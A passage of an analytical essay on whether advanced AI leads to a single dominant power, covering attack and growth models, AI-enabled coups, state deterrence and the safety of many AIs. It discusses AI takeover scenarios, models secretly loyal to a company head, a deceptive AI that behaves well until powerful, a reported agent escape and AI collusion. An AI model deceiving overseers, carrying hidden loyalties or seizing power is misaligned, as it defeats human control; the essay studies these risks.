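The first change treats the race as the leader's decision whether to attack its rival. Suppose the leader values victory at 100 and leaving its rival alone at 50. If it values a failed attack at 40, because it would lose some trade and waste effort, it should attack whenever its chance of success is above 17 per cent. The threshold rises to 50 per cent if it values failure at 0, and to 75 per cent at −100. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial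 penalty. They have in mind AIs acting for themselves, but the penalty would often be substantial for companies and states, since failure could mean prison for a company's executives or nuclear war for a state.

Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be six months ahead or six months behind has a lower chance of winning if it attacks, and more reason to fear being attacked, than one that knows it is ahead. Companies are in roughly this position today, because they can't test each other's unreleased models. Political scientists usually expect secrecy to cause wars, since rivals who know each other's strength can agree on terms without fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get the opposite result because they assume their AIs can't make deals.

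The leader's chance of defeating every rival falls quite quickly as the number of rivals grows. If the attack on each rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of defeating all of them is 59 per cent with five rivals and 35 per cent with ten. The leader would also have to split its resources among the attacks. But the chances might not be independent. If all the rivals ran the same software with the same weaknesses, defeating five might be little harder than defeating one.

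Even complete success in this model does not produce a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because it leaves one AI without AI rivals in a world that still has governments and armies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say their model is a poor fit for a conflict between an AI and humanity, which would look more like a conventional war, and in which "lag" and "takeoff" have no natural meaning for the human side. An AI that won such a war would still have to keep control afterwards. The United States drove the Taliban from power within months in 2001, but they were governing Afghanistan again twenty years later. An AI with millions of loyal copies might be a much better occupier, though it would need many robots or human helpers.

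### How investment changes the balance

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the attack will probably be quicker than the defence, partly because small investments in cyber security tend to favour attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens as both sides invest more. The offence-defence balance (how easy attacking is compared with defending) can shift even if neither side increases its investment relative to the other.

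Their model of software is simple. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds and repairs *D*. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has about 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and reaches zero if both find all 100. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

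Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army can't cover a long border, so an invader can concentrate its forces on a gap. In 1940 Germany avoided the Maginot Line, the fortifications on France's eastern border, by attacking through Belgium. France had not built similar defences along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

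Missiles are an exception, because a defender can't fill the whole sky with interceptors. If one interceptor meets each missile and stops it 90 per cent of the time, an attack with 10 missiles gets one through on average, and an attack with 1,000 gets 100 through. A weaker state with enough missiles can therefore still threaten a would-be singleton with terrible retaliation. For large swarms of drones, Garfinkel and Dafoe think more investment may eventually favour the defender, but they are far from certain.

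The leader and the follower won't be equally good at finding flaws. If the leader found 95 of the 100 and the follower found 60, the leader would have 38 left to use. If the follower also found 95, the leader would have about 5. A follower can therefore be fairly safe without matching the leader, as long as it finds nearly all the flaws. But the formula assumes that each side finds flaws at random. If some flaws are so subtle that only the leader's AI can find them, the follower will miss them however many machines it assigns to the search.

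In the short run, automation could favor either attackers or defenders. Better tools help attackers at first in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But different AIs may find many of the same software flaws, which helps defenders. In the long run, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to benefit decisively if they can find the great majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

### AI and cyber security in 2026

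The best recent evidence comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was much better than any public one at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models.

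The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The biggest fall was in flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the firm disclosed them.

In a comparison with large firms outside China, Mosk finds no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited, so the smaller share does not mean that there were fewer attacks. If a firm discloses two and a half times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share exploited falls from 1.4 to about 0.6 per cent. The firms found many more flaws without giving attackers new targets, which is still a good result. Mosk also warns that the data don't show how many flaws remain undiscovered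 or whether users installed the fixes.

Who got the model matters as much to the singleton question as what the model did. Anthropic chose which companies could strengthen their defences first, and the Chinese firms made no comparable gain although they had Chinese AI models. A leader that kept its best AI for itself and its partners could leave everyone else with longer defence times. Outside researchers might narrow the gap a little. Those who had previously studied only the favoured firms' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

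The news from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) became less reassuring during the autumn. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the agency's annual report of 3 November says it expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can change them. The agency adds that this is "not a given". Officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws.

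Three weeks later the agency described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, but AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the government's AI Security Institute had built.

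These findings are compatible because large firms with early access to the best AI can become more secure while organisations with old, unpatched systems become less secure. Frontier developers have more money and expertise than most of the victims, but they also hold some of the world's most valuable secrets.

Breaking into a rival's computers also falls far short of disabling it permanently, which is what an attack means in the Lag-Attack-Defence model. A company could restore its work from backups and build better defences. But an attack that only delayed a rival could still be useful. If it delayed the rival by six weeks, a three-month lag would become four and a half months, and the next attack would be more likely to succeed. A single-round model leaves out this cumulative effect.

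The balance between offense and defense may differ for other kinds of attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might not have to attack anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a country that simply grows until it produces more than 99 per cent of the world's output. If all economies grow at the same steady rate, this never happens, because their relative sizes stay the same. But AI and robots could let an economy turn output into more workers, who produce more output, and so on. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought illustrates this with a formula:

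*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

*Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The formula describes the same runaway growth as the earlier one for AI capability, with an exponent of 2. Suppose two economies that don't trade start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output. When the larger one has grown tenfold, it has 86 per cent of the total, and when it has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 per cent. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much, and the argument fails if it doesn't.

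Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded freely with each other, their combined output would grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought considers it plausible that the country leading in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would put the United States at about 70 per cent. (If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a third to eight-thirds, its share would be 73 per cent.) Britain's lead didn't last, though, because other countries copied its machines.

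No country can make everything it needs. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week would recover in 11 days. The leader could also cut its trade ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms.

The most convincing objection to a lasting lead is that other countries could copy the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by helping foreigners build better machines. People abroad could then study and reproduce those machines. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is that the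 United States and its allies, who already have more than half of world output, extend today's export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Several allied governments would not be a singleton unless they permanently acted as one.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying once AIs do the research, because there will be no human employees to leak secrets or spy. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if the rest of the world didn't attack it or impose a very strict embargo. This may be right about research secrets, but buyers can still take apart robots and other products and copy them.

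A single company would find it harder still. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI and $1 trillion of capital would need almost nine doublings to match that. If its monopoly lasted nine more months, its factories and robots would have to double every month to catch up in time. Forethought first estimated a doubling time of about a year, so catching up would take almost nine years, but it now thinks very rapid growth is more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software.

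Claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system would no longer depend much on its share of the Earth's economy. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources. But even a proportional share would lock in a lead that other countries might otherwise have closed.

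### Whether weaker parties would combine

The usual argument against slow domination is that everyone else can see it coming and will join forces. A leader with 40 per cent of the world's power can beat rivals with 25, 20 and 15 per cent separately, but together they have 60. The point about trade is similar, since the smaller economies outgrow the leader as a bloc. If growth eventually slows, the coalition only has to hold until its members catch up.

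This is a strong reply where power can be added together, as when three countries pool their chips, factories and soldiers. Pooling doesn't combine their AIs' abilities in the same way, because three models that are each six months behind the leader's are still six months behind when used together. A coalition would have more AI workers but not better ones, unless its members also shared their research secrets and made faster progress together.

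The coalition also has to form in time. If a leader starts with 20 per cent of the world's power, and its power keeps doubling relative to everyone else's combined, it will hold half after two doublings. That takes two years if each doubling takes a year, and two months if each takes a month. European powers needed seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815 to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France for good, and the first five failed. They could keep trying because France never got so far ahead that another attempt was hopeless.

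Rivals would easily notice a giant new data centre or an economy that doubled every year, but a sudden improvement in software would be much harder to see. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which a nuclear-armed state secretly reaches superintelligence first and becomes dominant. If AIs did nearly all the research, the project would also have few people who could warn outsiders. A leader that stops selling its best models could be a warning sign, but companies already hold models back for safety reasons, so rivals might not know how to interpret it. Even if they were worried, each might wait for another to take the risk of acting first.

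The leader could also try to draw some of them away by offering separate deals. With 40 per cent of the power, it needs only one partner for a majority, even the one with 15 per cent, while the coalition has a majority only if all three members stay. France managed something like this in 1795, when Prussia made a separate peace and left the First Coalition.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, give two reasons why such bargains fail. Each side may hide its strength, and neither may be able to trust the other to keep its word. A follower that makes concessions to avoid an attack becomes weaker and so a more tempting target later. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that both problems are especially likely between AIs and humans, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. The partner with 15 per cent should therefore worry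 that the leader will turn on it next.

A coalition against the leader can still break up even if its members mistrust the leader, because they also have to trust each other. The leader can also provide medicines, weapons or access to its AI in advance, so that its partner doesn't have to rely on a promise. Aid that made the partner much stronger would create a new rival. But the leader may need its partner to stay out of the way for only a few months, and a government that expects to lose anyway may prefer a doubtful deal to a fight.

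## How governments could create or prevent a singleton

A government could create a singleton even if AI developers stayed almost level, or prevent one even if a developer pulled far ahead. For example, the United States could merge its five largest developers, which would turn a close commercial race into a single national project. If it instead made a developer with a large lead sell its best models to everyone, much of that lead would disappear. People with political power would make these decisions, although compute and the lags between developers affect how hard the decisions would be to carry out.

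Politics could lead to a singleton by at least five routes, and on each of them somebody could still get in the way:

| Route | Who could still prevent a singleton |
|---|---|
| A state merges or takes over its AI developers | Other states with AI or nuclear weapons |
| A head of government allies with the leading company | Courts, legislators and soldiers at home, then other states |
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | The democracies, and any other nuclear power |
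| A company outgrows its own state | That state, then all the others |
| Rivals merge or accept one authority | Any member strong enough to leave |

### The odds of rule by a few people

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who gave the first assumption a 70 per cent chance, and the second the same chance if the first came true, would get about 11 per cent for this kind of outcome.

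Presidents, prime ministers and dictators are involved in more than half of this risk. The two routes nonplus gives the most weight are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because the state where the company is based would probably notice its growing power and could step in.

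These numbers are mostly judgement. nonplus combined gut estimates of the answer with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a guess into steps can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no evidence, and small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. A route with four steps has a 24 per cent chance if each step has a 70 per cent chance, but 13 per cent if each step has 60 per cent and 41 per cent if each has 80 per cent. nonplus gives wide ranges for this reason, and the ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total.

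The 23 per cent also differs from the chance of a singleton, because twenty people in two hostile camps could control the future without forming one, and a democratic world federation would be a singleton that this estimate leaves out. Either a singleton or control by so few people would be far from today's distribution of power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by a careers organisation, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1 per cent.

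### AI workers who never refuse an order

Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. A coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. A leader with enough robots and AI agents trained to obey one person could seize power without human supporters, keep the economy running through a general strike, and later replace anyone who had helped.

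This makes an alliance between a head of government and an AI company especially dangerous. The head of government has legal authority over the army and the civil service but depends on people to carry out orders, and the company, which has no army, can supply workers who obey. Neither has to defeat the other, which may be why nonplus ranks this route so high.

The loyalty could also be secret. Davidson and colleagues describe military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. The head of an AI company would be well placed to arrange this, since he could tell his AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models would then build their successors. Researchers can't yet read a model's goals from its weights, so an army that bought the robots would have trouble ruling out a secret loyalty. A third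 danger is that a few officials or executives keep the best AI for weapons, hacking and strategy to themselves, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

The argument is weaker in the near term because loyal AI requires solving the alignment problem, at least well enough for the AI to serve one person. A president who couldn't be sure his robots would obey him might fear them more than his generals. Replacing an army would also take years of purchases that others would notice. But Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to rush the process, and AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda would need far less hardware.

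They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that hidden loyalties in one company's AI can't affect every system. This works only if several suppliers have AI of similar quality. A close race between AI companies therefore gives a country protection against a coup that a single leading company, however well regulated, could not.

A coup in one country would not by itself create a singleton. In a shorter post, *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone seeking control of the whole world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI. That is plausible as a first step, but their report is mainly about the coup. After it, the new ruler would still face all the difficulties of attacking or outgrowing other states.

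A small group might also take power without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, discusses a future in which Americans still vote, usually for whoever offers the best material benefits, and are content because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. This route would be harder to resist than a coup because there would be no particular day on which a soldier or a judge could refuse to go along.

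### An autocracy in the lead

An autocrat already holds power at home, so he would need fewer steps to create a singleton. But China, the obvious candidate, has about a seventh of America's compute, and its best model was four to five months behind the frontier in mid-2026. To overtake the United States soon, it would probably need to steal the leading models and research methods, or benefit from a long American pause. Even then, it would lack the chips to run as many copies of its models as the United States could.

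Today's figures are a much weaker guide to 2060, when China could well be making all the chips it wants. nonplus's estimate covers the whole century, so it is compatible with a very low risk from this route over the next five years. The leading autocracy in 2060 might also be a country that is now a democracy.

### Whether a state can restrain its own companies

nonplus's 8 per cent for company leaders depends on governments noticing the problem in time. That isn't guaranteed when a company can keep its best models and most of its evidence about AI-run research private. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that a new White House task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, is working on how companies should report breaches, hacks and rogue models. Such reports would help officials notice an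 AI that disobeyed its developer. They would be less help against an AI that obeyed its developer completely.

Cotra, who fears that a company could become more powerful than its government during a fast takeoff, considers three remedies. The government could try to keep several companies at the same level, but this would be hard to do, and a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. She is more interested in two rules. One would require companies to sell to anyone whatever model they use internally. The other would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing that training.

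The first rule would stop a leading company from keeping its AI to itself, though the company could comply on paper by charging an enormous price. It would also put the most dangerous models on sale. The second rule doesn't depend on rivals keeping up, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the law. Both need an outside party to check compliance. Linch, one of Cotra's readers, also worries about a government takeover of the AI companies, and thinks it is much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

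The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best test so far of what happens when a state and a frontier developer disagree. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

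The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is a mild version of Cotra's fear that a state could come to depend on AI that someone else controls. The government showed it could punish a developer, but it did not take Anthropic over, and the company released a record-setting model in November while the designation was in force.

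But the Pentagon could risk this fight because OpenAI and Google sell comparable models. If Anthropic had been two years ahead of everyone, refusing to buy from it would have hurt the Pentagon more than the company, and the government would have had to accept the restrictions or use force. The case is therefore decent evidence of how a government deals with AI companies when several compete, but weak evidence of how it would deal with one that had a large lead. The case also bears on the risk of coups, because a supplier's restrictions are one of the few checks on what a head of government can do with AI, and here the government was unwilling to accept them.

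### One Western project or several

The American government has taken over whole industries before. It ran most of the country's railways from the end of 1917 until 1920. In 1952, however, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. So the government could take over the AI developers, but doing so would be much easier with legislation.

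Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether a single project would be wise. One argument for it is that American companies could no longer cut corners on safety to beat each other. Pooling their chips should also increase the lead over China, leaving more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, as assumed earlier, pooling it would be worth about six months of progress, which would more than double China's recent lag.

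China, however, could respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A single American project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If politicians had justified the American merger as a way to beat China, they might find it very hard to pause later, even with a comfortable lead. Competition between companies also helps safety in some ways, since rivals inspect each other's products and publish safety research to look responsible.

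The arguments about security are more evenly balanced. One project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government expertise. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. If it were big enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small projects. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies, but acknowledges that its researchers aren't experts on this.

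The strongest objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power. It would remove the competitors who have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the merged project would no longer need to sell its best AI to keep up with rivals. The project would also be closer to the government, because a president can pay far more attention to one project than to five. Its designers could reduce these problems by letting many companies adapt its models and sell them to the public. But the people in charge could drop this policy once they were powerful enough, so it would be less dependable than having companies that share their AI because they need customers.

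Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though it stresses that it is very unsure. This guess depends partly on Forethought's fairly low estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, below 10 per cent. Someone who put that risk at 50 per cent could accept the rest of the argument and still favour a single project, if they believed it would reduce racing.

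Forethought disputes the claim, made by some supporters of centralisation, that it will happen anyway. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the market and both make money. The government can also protect its security interests through defence contracts and partnerships without owning anything.

A leader might still pull away by using AI to do its research. To limit this, Forethought suggests making the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the growth rates used above, those models would be about eleven months behind, so the rule would change nothing among companies that are only a few months apart. If AI made progress ten times faster, those models would be only about five weeks behind. The rule would therefore start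 to matter roughly when a short lead began to mean a large gap in capability.

A single Western project would not be a singleton while China had its own. But fewer parties would be able to stop whoever controlled it, and a singleton could later form through an agreement between just two projects or the victory of one over the other.

### Altman's three endgames

At a staff meeting in October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly described three ways to develop superintelligence safely and said that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which one to promote. This second-hand account comes from The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a detailed Chinese summary of that report by 龙, attributes the account to two people familiar with the matter.

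Altman's first endgame, which he is said to prefer, is an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The second is a merger of the main AI laboratories, or at least of their output, with all participating countries receiving the resulting models. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", after Yudkowsky, the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement uses its wealth to deprive everyone else of compute and, in Altman's phrase, "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that run AI). "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, according to The News International.

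The labels are a little unfair. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), another Chinese account, points out that Hassabis recently proposed an industry standards body, which is much more modest than a merger. Companies would at first voluntarily submit models to it for testing before release. In 2022, Yudkowsky used burning all GPUs as an example of how drastic an action would have to be to stop other people from building dangerous AI, and said he wasn't recommending it. 龙 reports that some OpenAI staff took the third label as a dig at Anthropic because Yudkowsky has connections with some of its leading figures.

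Only the third endgame is clearly a singleton, and it would also require the company to overpower governments. An international agency could become one if it could overrule every state, including its founders. The IAEA lacks that power. It can inspect sites and report violations, but North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. A similar agency for AI would not create a singleton, and it would also struggle to stop a determined state. An agency strong enough to stop any state would protect better against that danger, but it would be far more dangerous if someone captured it. A merged laboratory raises a similar problem because its member governments would compete to control it.

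The first two endgames both need companies or governments to cooperate on a large scale, and Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground in the meantime. If every leading company reasons like this, each will keep racing while sincerely hoping for an agreement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a public proposal that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made on 30 November. They want all developers to accept shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI has shown some willingness to accept delays for the sake of safety. By its own account, it paused training and testing of its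 most capable models in September after an agent escaped, but a temporary pause by one company is much easier than a lasting agreement among all of them.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law is a useful barrier to a private version of the "Demis plan", and to a rich developer buying up its competitors after a crash. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the authorities in advance, and the authorities can ask a court to block the deal before the companies combine.

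Antitrust law is much weaker against a company that wins by having better AI. American law forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by unfairly excluding competitors, but it doesn't forbid having one. Cases are also slow. The government sued Google over its search business in 2020, and a court took until August 2024 to rule that Google had kept its monopoly illegally. If AI-run research turned a three-month lead into a decisive one within a year, a case against the leading company would have barely begun by then.

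Antitrust law can also discourage the agreements that might keep a race under control. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Antitrust law protects far less well against a government that wants a single national project than against a private monopoly, because the government could change the law.

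### Deterrence between states

Other states are the last obstacle on almost every route to a singleton, and they might act before anyone had won. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state which saw a rival heading for AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, then attack the power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every great power expects sabotage, none has much reason to bid for supremacy. Hendrycks et al. warn that an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project would be easy to spot and would provoke this kind of sabotage.

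The argument is persuasive because sabotage doesn't require AI as good as the leader's. A country with missiles but no frontier AI developer could threaten a data centre that took two years to build. Such threats would make a plural future more likely even if AI research strongly favoured the first mover.

Critics including the forecaster Peter Wildeford and several analysts at RAND, an American think tank, doubt that such deterrence would be as stable as the nuclear kind. A nuclear launch is unmistakable and both sides know what would follow, but nobody can say which training run amounts to a bid for dominance. A software breakthrough might not be visible from abroad. The leader in AI could also spread its work over many sites or hide copies of its models.

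Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, so a state can wait until it is certain it has been attacked, but sabotage of a rival's AI project has to come early, when the evidence is still doubtful. If the resulting chance of a mistaken strike were 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be about 33 per cent. A government that believed its rival was weeks from supremacy might also attack even if it expected nuclear retaliation, because waiting would seem no safer.

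Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend reducing these dangers by making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection. Inspection would help most, because a state that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to strike on suspicion. It would also be a first step towards the kind of international agency Altman says he wants.

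## Which outcome is safer, and how to prepare for many AIs

Whether governments should try to prevent a singleton depends partly on whether a world with many AIs would be safer. Neither outcome is safe by default. Nobody could undo a bad singleton. A world with many AIs could survive a lot of mistakes, but they would keep happening.

### What a singleton could prevent

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. For example, two countries that fear each other may both build expensive weapons and be no safer, which is a loss even if they never go to war. An authority above both countries could end such an arms race.

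Bostrom also thinks a singleton could help with longer-term problems. He cites a model by Hanson in which rival colonisers of space, with no singleton to restrain them, use up resources that belong to everyone. He also worries about evolution, because the kinds of mind that spread fastest aren't necessarily the kinds worth having. A singleton could change which kinds do well. It could also share out the gains from AI before one country or person seized them.

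These benefits depend on the singleton being good. As Bostrom puts it, "All the eggs are in one basket." When a country ruins its economy today, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and better ideas can reach it from abroad. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, because it would have no neighbours. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it as a precaution. That would guard against stagnation, but not against the singleton turning bad, since it could abolish those societies.

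Many coordination problems can also be solved without a singleton. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the agreement worked without a world state. But substitutes for those chemicals were fairly cheap, and countries had little to gain by cheating. If cheating on an agreement about superintelligence might gain a country everything, a singleton's power to enforce the rules would be unusually valuable.

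### Second chances and checks on power

If many parties hold power, developers can learn from a misaligned AI before they build the next one, and newer AIs will probably surpass it before long. Suppose the first advanced AI has a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned, and developers learn enough from each attempt to halve the risk. By the fourth attempt, the risk is about 6 per cent. If the first AI becomes a singleton, developers don't get another attempt, so the risk that matters is the initial 50 per cent.

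This reasoning assumes that developers can see the failures. If an AI behaved well until it had enough power to stop pretending, developers would not learn of the flaw from its behavior until then, and its successors might already have the same flaw.

Naam, who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He would like developers to use their AIs to check one another's. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also argues that one organisation would put less effort into finding its model's faults than a whole industry would, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily. The post warns that competition for ultimate power favours ruthless people. Its historical argument, which links unipolar government with totalitarianism and genocide, is weaker because the world has never had a singleton and the worst totalitarian states of the twentieth century arose among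 rival powers.

Altman reportedly dislikes the idea of domination by one company, which fits the title of a 2026 Cheeky Pint podcast interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. He would have commercial reasons to say this even if he didn't believe it, because a company that said it wanted to dominate would alarm its customers and its government.

Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that one AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. That seems the right test, because checks and balances work when a party can do only limited harm before the others react, and are much less useful if the first serious offence kills everyone.

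### How many AIs have to be aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend a world with many AIs using a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. In a large population of superintelligences, about a tenth would then be on humanity's side. They think people would be safer with that minority of powerful advocates than with a one-in-ten chance that a single superintelligence shared their values.

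Whether they are right depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect people. The table compares one AI with ten whose chances of alignment are independent:

| Chance that each AI is aligned | The only AI is aligned | At least one of ten is aligned | At least five of ten are aligned | All ten are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 62% | 0.1% |
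| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 35% |

Ten AIs are always safer than one if a single aligned AI can protect everyone. But they are always more dangerous if a single misaligned AI can cause a disaster that the others can't stop. In that case, even if each AI is 90 per cent likely to be aligned, there is only a 35 per cent chance that all ten are. If it takes about half of the AIs to protect everyone, having ten helps when alignment usually works and hurts when it usually fails. At the thought experiment's 10 per cent chance of alignment, ten AIs would almost never include five aligned ones, so the argument works only if a small minority of AIs can defend humanity against a large majority.

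Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that people could still have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. But small states usually have something to offer, such as a vote, a port or some troops. People would have a lot to offer at first, because they own the data centres and run the governments, but they might have very little to offer a group of superintelligences that could set up its own.

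The figures also hold only if one AI's chance of being aligned doesn't depend on the others', but developers use similar training methods and hire each other's staff. If ten AIs share one method that either works for all of them or fails for all of them, the chance that at least one is aligned drops from 65 per cent to 10 per cent, and the other nine AIs add no safety. If the shared method instead has an 80 per cent chance of being hopeless and a 20 per cent chance of giving each AI a separate 50 per cent chance of being aligned, each AI's overall chance is still 10 per cent, and the chance that at least one is aligned rises only to 20 per cent.

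Sharing alignment methods reduces the risk when one misaligned AI is enough for disaster. Ten AIs that are each 90 per cent likely to be aligned have a 90 per cent chance of all being aligned if they succeed or fail together, but only about a 35 per cent chance if their outcomes are independent. Using different methods is safer when one aligned AI can protect everyone. Developers might have to choose between sharing a method that is 90 per cent likely to work for everyone and keeping ten separate methods that each have an even chance. They should share the better method unless they are confident that one aligned AI would be enough.

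### Collusion, conflict and copied mistakes

Ten aligned AIs could still cause a catastrophe, because each might be aligned with a different owner. For example, two armies of perfectly obedient AIs can fight a war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways groups of AIs go wrong into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, the AIs have the same goal but fail to achieve it together. In collusion, they cooperate when people need them to compete.

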